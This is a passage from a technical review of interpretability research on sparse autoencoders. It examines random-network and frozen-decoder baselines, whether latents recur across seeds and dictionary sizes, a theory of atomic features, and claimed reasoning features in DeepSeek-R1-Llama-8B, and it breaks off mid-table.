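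To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, the researchers took its strongest examples and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

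In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers depended less on any single token. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise like this. The noise control had the highest entropy, because its latents were active on tokens with nothing in common. High entropy is therefore a sign of abstraction only if the label also predicts the latent's activity. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have lower label scores. The trained version also had latents that responded to many tokens but whose labels still predicted their activity, as one would expect of latents for abstract concepts.

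This is good evidence that training makes a difference that average label scores don't show. But Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, and it uses only the examples that activate each latent most strongly. A latent that responded strongly to "doctor" and weakly to "nurse", "surgeon" and "clinic" could therefore seem to respond only to "doctor".

An average score can hide differences in what latents respond to. Suppose that 90 of 100 latents from a random network respond to single tokens and score 0.9, while the other 10 have no theme and score 0.5. In the trained network, 40 latents respond to single tokens and score 0.9, 50 respond to abstract concepts and score 0.8 because such concepts are harder to describe, and 10 have no theme and score 0.5. The trained network averages 0.81 and the random network 0.86, although only the trained network has latents that respond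 to abstract concepts.

### The one-layer control

Two years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had run their random control on a one-layer model and reached the opposite conclusion, that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. Many of the latents from the random model responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as program code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. According to Heap and colleagues, label scores also separated the trained one-layer model from the random one.

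Both groups found that a random network yields mostly latents for single tokens. They disagree about whether label scores distinguish random networks from trained ones, and model size may explain part of the disagreement. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap on the smallest Pythia model, which is closest in size to the one Bricken and colleagues studied. The scoring also differed, since Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict how strongly a latent would be active, while fuzzing needs only a yes or a no.

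The result doesn't seem to depend on the autoencoder being large enough to have a separate latent for every common token. The very small autoencoders for Pythia-1b had about 4,000 latents, as many as Bricken and colleagues used, and their label scores were no lower.

The one-layer control supports Bricken and colleagues' conclusion about their own model, but it can't replace a control on a larger one. Claude 3 Sonnet is far larger than any model in either experiment, and the trend in Pythia suggests that label scores would be even less informative for Sonnet.

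### Features of the data and features of the network

The best reply to these results is that the latents from random networks reflect real structure in the model's input. That structure exists before the model processes the input, and a random network can preserve it.

Heap and colleagues show why with a short argument. Suppose that each input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a long list, which can be written as $x = Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ lists how strongly each one is present, with most entries at zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

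$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The list $z$ stays the same, and only the directions change. For example, suppose the token "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1). A layer that computes $(2a - b,\ a + 3b)$ from an input $(a, b)$ sends "cat" to (2, 1) and "dog" to (−1, 3). An autoencoder can still learn one latent for each token.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed random noise through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the output with fewer active latents than it needed for the input. They leave open how much of the Pythia results comes from structure in the text and how much from structure the network adds. If the second effect is important, some latents reflect the network's design rather than the text or anything learned. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argued, for images, that a random network's architecture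 already shapes what it represents, so an explanation that does not depend on the weights may still be informative about the architecture.

This suggests a distinction between features of the data and features of the network. A feature of the data is a pattern in the input, such as the word "tasks", that would show up in the activations of almost any network that passes its input along. A feature of the network is something the network had to learn to compute, such as whether a program contains an error, which depends on the relationships among many tokens.

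Trained networks contain both latents that track a concept and latents that track a single word. In the first layer of the trained Pythia model, one latent's strongest examples all contain the word "Security", much like the latents from the random versions. An autoencoder doesn't separate the two kinds, since its loss rewards any direction that helps rebuild the activations. Readers can't always tell from a latent's examples which kind it is, either. If every strong example contains the phrase "economic development", the latent might track a concept or just the word "development".

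Whether a latent reflects learning can depend on whether the network keeps its learned embeddings. In a network with random embeddings, the tokens of Arabic script have nothing in common at the input, so no single direction represents Arabic there. An autoencoder could learn a latent for each Arabic token, but a latent for all of them would have to come from the way later layers mix neighbouring tokens. In the version of Pythia that keeps its learned embeddings, tokens with related meanings may already lie close together, so a latent for a group of related words could reflect learning even though most of the network is random.

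A latent that reflects a feature of the data can still matter to the trained network. For example, a random network would probably also yield a latent that responds only to the token "not", but a trained model is likely to use that information whenever it interprets a negated sentence. Comparing with a random network can show that a latent would have existed without training, but not whether the trained model uses it.

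How much a random network preserves also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and co-authors, which found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A single rare word often corresponds to a concept in language, but a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, depends on the arrangement of several pieces. A network that only passes its input along therefore doesn't represent a fork as a separate signal.

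### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues instead asked whether an autoencoder would score well even if it had learned very little itself. Their test on artificial activations used features that occurred independently of one another. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.64. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.) The other three designs explained 77 to 84% of the variance, but their average cosines were between 0.31 and 0.44, so they still matched the true directions poorly when features were correlated.

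Both tests show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well without finding the right directions. TopK did much better in both, so the tests don't show that sparse autoencoders can't find them.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and froze different parts. Here the language model was fully trained, and only the autoencoder was partly random. They used three baselines:

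- In the **Frozen Decoder**, every latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, trains as usual.
- In the **Frozen Encoder**, the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the directions and the threshold for activity.
- In the **Soft-Frozen Decoder**, every direction starts out random and can move, as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains as usual.

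They gave each autoencoder 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. Besides reconstruction and label scores, they measured probing (how well a single latent separates texts by a concept such as their language) and editing (whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others). The table shows results for one design, BatchTopK, at layer 12.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing (guessing gives 0.5) | Editing |
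|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines' label and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but their probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline achieved all three, since the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.66 on probing and the Frozen Decoder scored 0.55 on editing.

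The Frozen Decoder's directions in this table are also only partly random. The researchers drew them so that, as a group, they vary in the same way as Gemma's real activations. When the directions were drawn evenly from all possible directions, the Frozen Decoder's probing score was 0.67.

The fully trained autoencoder did significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two designs and three layers of Gemma and Llama, with three seeds each. It did better in all 30 on explained variance. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the baselines as a group, though the differences on probing are often small.

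On Llama 3 8B, a baseline that scores close to the trained autoencoder on editing may have achieved very little. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score. One Frozen Decoder explained none of the variance and its probing score was exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

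Another problem with the label scores is that they depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder could still learn, so only the Frozen Encoder baseline tests what happens when the patterns of activity are largely random. Its latents scored far lower than those of the fully trained autoencoder, which averaged 0.90, but about 30% still scored above 0.7, a sizeable share for random weights. Similarly, the top sentences for random directions in BERT had a common theme as often as those for neurons. A trained language model's activations contain so much information about the text that even an arbitrary direction can pick up something recognisable.

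### How random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has the most striking figures, so it matters whether its directions are really close to random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are. They calculate that the chance of any given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with one of the 73,728 random starting directions is below one in $10^{315}$. They conclude that such an autoencoder can score well without learning meaningful directions.

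The calculation is correct, but it only rules out that a latent points exactly at the feature. A latent can still lean a long way towards it. Suppose that a latent starts in a random direction $s$, and that the feature's direction $f$ is at right angles to $s$. Both have length 1. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

This direction also has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the starting point is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. The latent has turned about 37 of the 90 degrees that separated it from the feature.

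Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The closest of the 73,728 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A cosine of 0.6 is roughly 30 times the typical value, so an autoencoder that reaches it has learned a good deal about the feature's direction.

A direction $d$ that points only partly along a feature may be enough for editing, because the edit still mostly changes what the researcher wanted to change. If a researcher moves an activation by 10 along $d$, it moves by 6 along the feature and by 8 along the random direction $s$. Since $s$ is almost at right angles to any other given feature, the activation moves by only about 0.2 along each of those.

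Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds their results for a Frozen Decoder whose directions they drew uniformly, as they did for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. It also adds the highest cosine that a latent can reach with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
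|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing scored 0.56 with fixed directions. Letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a limit of 0.95) raised the score to 0.68, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to the fully trained autoencoder. Explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The good editing scores depend on what the directions learned, so they don't show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

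Korznikov and colleagues could reply that this is their concern. If small turns are enough for good scores, good scores don't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. In one ordinary training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. Their artificial test required a cosine of 0.8 to count as recovery, so 0.6 would not qualify. This reply is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the word "random" suggests. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is closer to an autoencoder that stopped training early than to a random one, and its results show that editing scores can't distinguish roughly right directions from exactly right ones.

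Probing scores, by contrast, hardly changed under the limit. The Frozen Decoder scored about as well as the versions whose decoders could move, and not far below the fully trained autoencoder. This shows that a good probing score is almost no evidence that a latent's direction is correct. Learning may still matter for probing, because the encoder was free to learn in each case. Korznikov and colleagues add that the test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and some latents will correlate with a concept by chance.

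They recommend that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder also train the frozen baselines and compare them on each metric. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar rule to retraining. It reports every similarity score between two runs next to the score that random directions would give.

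## Whether retraining finds the same features

Retraining tests whether an autoencoder's latents depend on the random seed. A researcher trains a second autoencoder on the same network with a different seed, then checks whether its latents match those of the first. If an autoencoder recovers the network's features, the two sets of latents should be much the same. They often differ, even when people can name many of the latents in both.

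*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of the earlier example with coloured shapes. One dictionary (the set of directions that an autoencoder learns) has six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. Another has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square. All 15 latents are easy to name, but only the first six match what the network represents.

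When two dictionaries disagree, at least one of them has missed some features or contains latents that aren't features, even if both have good labels.

### How researchers match latents

Latents have no natural order, so the twelfth latent in one run doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another. Researchers usually compare latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, and they can match them in two ways. The simpler is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other run. One-to-one assignment uses each latent at most once and picks the set of pairs with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose two latents in the first run both point roughly the same way as the second run's only latent for legal text. Nearest-neighbour matching counts both as found again, while one-to-one assignment pairs one of them with the legal latent and leaves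 the other with an unrelated partner.

The researcher then needs a cut-off, often a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Matches this close don't arise by chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

But a cut-off of 0.7 can hide the kind of disagreement in the coloured shapes example. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a "blue square" latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Each of the six simple latents can then match a different one of the nine combinations. For example, red can match red circle, and circle can match green circle. Every colour and shape would seem to recur in a dictionary that has no latent for any of them. At a cut-off of 0.75, none of the six simple latents would have a match.

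Comparing when latents are active gives a different answer. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, "blue" is active on a third of the inputs and "blue square" on a ninth. The correlation between these two patterns is 0.5, so the pair fails a cut-off of 0.7.

### Runs that differ only by seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both assignments gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

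The two training runs shared only 42% of their latents, so together they produced about 52,000 different ones. If all of these are features of Pythia, each run missed more than a third of them.

Matching latents by nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one assignment barely changed the share that matched. The cosine similarities mostly fell into a high group and a low group, so many unmatched latents had no close counterpart.

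Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so combining more runs may never produce a complete list of features. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of them.

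Shared latents had higher label scores on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and its label had a detection score of 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and that latent's label scored 0.46. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs to show that a latent with a good label can be missing from a second run, so the pairs aren't typical.

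Agreement between training runs fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older ReLU design agreed more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents recurred. Higher agreement isn't a good reason to prefer ReLU, because TopK may be more accurate. It recovered the most true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data.

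A shared seed can also make agreement look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another group had reported matching latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Different starting points lead to different optima. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but that researchers shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of what the model uses.

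### New latents and split latents in larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues changed the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). One known problem was feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent in a smaller one. For example, Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64 split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

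If a larger dictionary only split a small dictionary's latents into more specific ones, the small dictionary would be a coarse but complete description. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error, a method called stitching. A latent that lowers the error adds information the small dictionary lacked, while one that raises it duplicates something already there, so the reconstruction counts it twice.

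"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. It then added latents from the second-smallest dictionary to the smallest. Latents with no cosine similarity above 0.7 to any latent in the smallest dictionary tended to lower the reconstruction error, and the paper calls these novel latents. The rest, which it calls reconstruction latents, tended to raise the error. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries the cutoff was 0.4, so a latent whose highest similarity is 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

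The GPT-2 boundary is only a rule of thumb, but the drop in error doesn't depend on it. Small dictionaries had left out some information entirely. Leask and colleagues went step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of overlapping ones, and both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to look for such combinations. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts they could label "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of these parts resembled latents from a smaller dictionary.

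The Einstein latent is therefore not atomic, since it can be broken into simpler parts, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds Einstein from those parts. The second autoencoder also looks for sparse combinations, and it would look for them in any set of related directions. GPT-2 could have a separate signal for Einstein that happens to lie near its signals for scientists and Germany.

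Leask and colleagues argue that simply training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't rule out that such units exist. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers have to choose how many latents can be active on an average input. They often treat this as a trade-off in which fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that one number is correct and that other settings produce wrong latents.

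Suppose a network represents courts along (1, 0) and crime along (0, 1), and that 40% of the texts concern both, 40% only courts and 20% only crime. An autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per text. If the latents match the network's two directions, every text about both subjects has a squared error of 1, for an average of 0.4 across all texts. If the crime latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it reconstructs the texts about both subjects perfectly. The texts about crime alone now have an error of 0.5, but the average falls to 0.1, so training would favour the blended direction.

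Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with two active latents on average learned all five directions. Another started from the correct directions but was limited to 1.8 active latents on average. During training, its latents for the other four features each gained a small component of the first feature's direction. When the researchers made the first feature less likely to occur with the others, these four latents gained a negative component of that direction instead.

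In a larger test with 50 features, the correct number of active latents was 11. With 18, many latents were still correct. With five, every latent was a mixture of features, but the mixtures had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct directions did under the same limit (4.88). A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the number is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it.

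The tendency to learn mixtures of features depends on which features occur together, not on the random seed, so two runs with too few active latents could learn the same wrong directions. Finding the same feature in both runs makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out an error that both runs share.

For real models, nobody knows the correct number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, because latents that contain the same stray features point in more similar directions. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and probing worked best near that point. The curve for Gemma was flat over a wide range, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too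 low. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents, which they consider too few for most autoencoders.

### A theory of atomic features

Dictionaries can disagree even if the network has one true list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from the familiar assumption that every activation is a sum of a few directions from such a list, each of which can be present more or less strongly. They call these directions atoms.

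Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that describe every activation exactly. If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ atoms for some input.

They give the example of a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save effort. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need that word plus another for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become the better choice.

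Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct imperfectly. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It has four main conditions:

- Every input has the same number of active atoms, $K$, and different small combinations of atoms give clearly different activations.
- Each atom sometimes appears without any given other atom.
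- The strengths of the active atoms vary over their whole range, in all proportions.
- The autoencoder uses the right $K$, and its reconstruction error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Under these conditions, a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$, at least approximately, whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit. As the dictionary grows, fewer atoms are left out, so the list of safe atoms gets longer and none of them drop off it.

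The coloured shapes do not meet the third condition because each colour or shape is either fully present or absent. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could fit only one ratio between them.

The theorem guarantees recovery of only a few atoms. Suppose the frequency of atom $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. The frequencies of the atoms beyond the first $m$ then add up to about $1/m$ times the same constant. Even if $C$ were 1, the theorem would therefore guarantee only 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and about 360 for one of 131,072. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

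A third theorem allows one atom to imply another, as "dog" implies "pet". Peng and colleagues use this case to explain feature splitting. An autoencoder with one latent for pets, dogs and cats uses it for all of them. With two latents, the best solution is to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn separate latents for pets, dogs and cats. A general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should therefore return when the dictionary is large enough.

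### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, which software can use to find related texts. The team trained TopK autoencoders in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, which they compared with five larger sizes, about 70% of latents were persistent. The table also gives results for two other sizes and, for Gemini, the share of latents that recurred in a dictionary of the same size trained with a new seed.

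| Latents | Larger sizes compared | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Recurring with a new seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries replace everything in smaller ones. They also fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. According to the atomic theory, small dictionaries contain mostly common atoms, which any good run should find, and large ones add rare atoms, which the theorem doesn't guarantee a run will find. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents or more, common latents were much more likely to persist.

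But the 70% figure depends on the settings. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents instead of 32 in the smaller dictionary, it fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

The 0.7 cut-off could also have counted blends as matches, as with the coloured shapes. Peng and colleagues repeated the test by comparing when latents were active, and 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. Most of the result therefore doesn't come from partners that merely point in a similar direction.

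To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the latents matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. The overlap between sparse dictionaries therefore doesn't come only from similarities between the texts.

The most telling example came from the third prediction. When the researchers embedded single English words, a general latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and then returned as the number of latents grew, as the theory predicts. With 512 latents, one was active on between 88% and 100% of the words in each of four groups, beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the closest latent was still active on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39% of the words in the other groups, which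 had latents of their own. With 131,072, a general latent was active on at least 93% of the words in every group, and the specific latents remained.

The dip vanished when the researchers allowed as many active latents in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument and suggests that much feature splitting comes from too strict a limit on active latents. If so, Leask and colleagues' doubts about larger dictionaries may apply less to dictionaries with a better-chosen limit.

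I think these tests make it reasonable to expect a stable core of common features, at least in embedding models. They are weaker evidence that the core consists of atoms. The theorem guarantees so few atoms that persistence far below 70% would also have satisfied it, and common latents might persist because training gives them more examples to learn from. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested activations from inside a language model, though they call this a natural next step. These activations may behave differently because they also carry the information the model needs to produce its next word.

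### Training data and shared subspaces

Too little training data can also make a dictionary hard to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million. But for one autoencoder design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

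In several settings, autoencoders trained on less data had higher label scores than the reference, so the scores did not reveal that their features would change with more data. A researcher who stopped training once reconstruction and labels looked good could end up with a dictionary that would change almost entirely with more data. Full agreement between runs may be impossible even with unlimited data, since Paulo and Belrose's runs still had different features after 8 billion tokens.

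Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge as the data grows. They assume that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Peng and colleagues' theorems give some reason to expect a single best dictionary, but they also depend on training coming close to the best solution. This assumption about training is the more doubtful of the two if Paulo and Belrose are right that different seeds end in different local optima.

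Two training runs can learn different individual latents that span the same space. Suppose the first run has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second has latents along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The latents within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between latents from different runs is 0.67, so no latents match at a cut-off of 0.7.

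In real networks, autoencoder latents that vary with the seed may still cluster in small subspaces that recur. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and co-authors that found this pattern, and also found that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Lan and co-authors found that the spaces covered by autoencoder latents are similar even across different language models.

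On this account, many unmatched latents arise because each run finds the same small space but different axes within it, so they aren't noise. This is reassuring for researchers who want to know whether the information is there, but less so for those who want to label it, because each label describes an axis that another run may not find. These latents may also matter even if their average contribution is small. Barez and colleagues report that rare and context-specific latents vary most between seeds, and averages hide rare effects.

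## Features said to represent reasoning

A latent that recurs in every training run can still have the wrong label. The risk is greater when the label names something abstract, because abstract behaviour tends to come with particular words. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often use "wait", "maybe" and "let me check" in their working. A latent that is active during this working might respond to the reasoning or only to the words.

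### Choosing latents by ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model with further training in reasoning. They assumed that the model is reasoning when it uses words that people use when reasoning. To find these words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on a set of problems with reference solutions to them. They took the words much more frequent in the written reasoning, removed most of those common in books, and chose ten by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

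They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of the model, using equal amounts of chat and reasoning text. They then gave each latent $i$ a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the latent's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average on all other tokens. Each fraction is the latent's share of all latents' activity. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent's activity is spread over the ten words. It ranges from 0, when all the activity belongs to one word, to 1, when the activity is the same for all ten.

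For example, suppose a latent accounts for 0.6% of all activity near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If its activity near the words is spread evenly across all ten, it scores 0.005. If that activity is split equally between two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score drops to 0.0016. $H_i$ lowers the scores of latents that respond to a single word, but the window makes it less effective, because in the phrase "But wait, maybe", a latent that is active only on "maybe" also counts as active near "But" and "wait".

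Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 latents with the highest scores, or 0.3% of the total. They read examples for all 200 and accepted the 46 that were active only where the relevant concept was present, appeared in varied reasoning tasks, and made the model more likely to write words that fit reasoning. They sorted the 46 into uncertainty, exploration (considering other possibilities) and reflection (going back over earlier steps).

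Reading the examples was a weak test of these labels. The latents had been selected using a score for being active near words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the examples came from the same collection of reasoning problems used to compute that score. A reader would therefore find expressions of doubt in the examples whether the latents tracked doubt or just those words. Similarly, someone who saw only Quora questions would have concluded that a neuron in BERT represented songs.

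### What changed when the researchers amplified the latents

Galichin and colleagues then amplified each of the 46 latents while the model solved MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They also tested the nine that helped, plus one that shortened the model's working, on AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They report results for seven of these ten, and the table shows four of the seven.

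| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of working on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

According to the abstract, amplifying the features raises performance by 2.2% and lengthens the written reasoning by 20.5%. These figures come from different latents, 4395 and 16778. Latent 61104 produced the largest gain, on AIME, but shortened the written reasoning on all three benchmarks.

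The gains are also small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and four of the seven latents raised the score by exactly one problem. On MATH-500, a gain of 0.5 points is two or three problems, and some of the 46 latents would probably raise the score that much by chance. The results on AIME and GPQA are better evidence, because the researchers did not use those benchmarks to choose the latents. Of the latents with printed results, all six that helped on MATH-500 also helped on AIME and GPQA.

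However, every comparison uses the same baseline, and it is unclear how that baseline was scored. The steering results are majority votes over four answers, but the unsteered scores are identical to those in another table, which reports single-answer accuracy. If the baseline is single-answer accuracy, some of the gain may come from voting. The table also has no row for amplifying randomly chosen latents.

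When the researchers banned the ten words from the model's working, its accuracy on AIME fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. When they banned ten words chosen at random from the same kind of text, it fell only to 48.6%. This suggests that the ten words contribute to the model's accuracy, but the experiment did not involve the latents.

In their other check, Galichin and colleagues tested whether reasoning training had created the latents. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. They counted a latent as present in the resulting autoencoder if one of that autoencoder's latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

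| Model | Text | Share of the 46 latents present |
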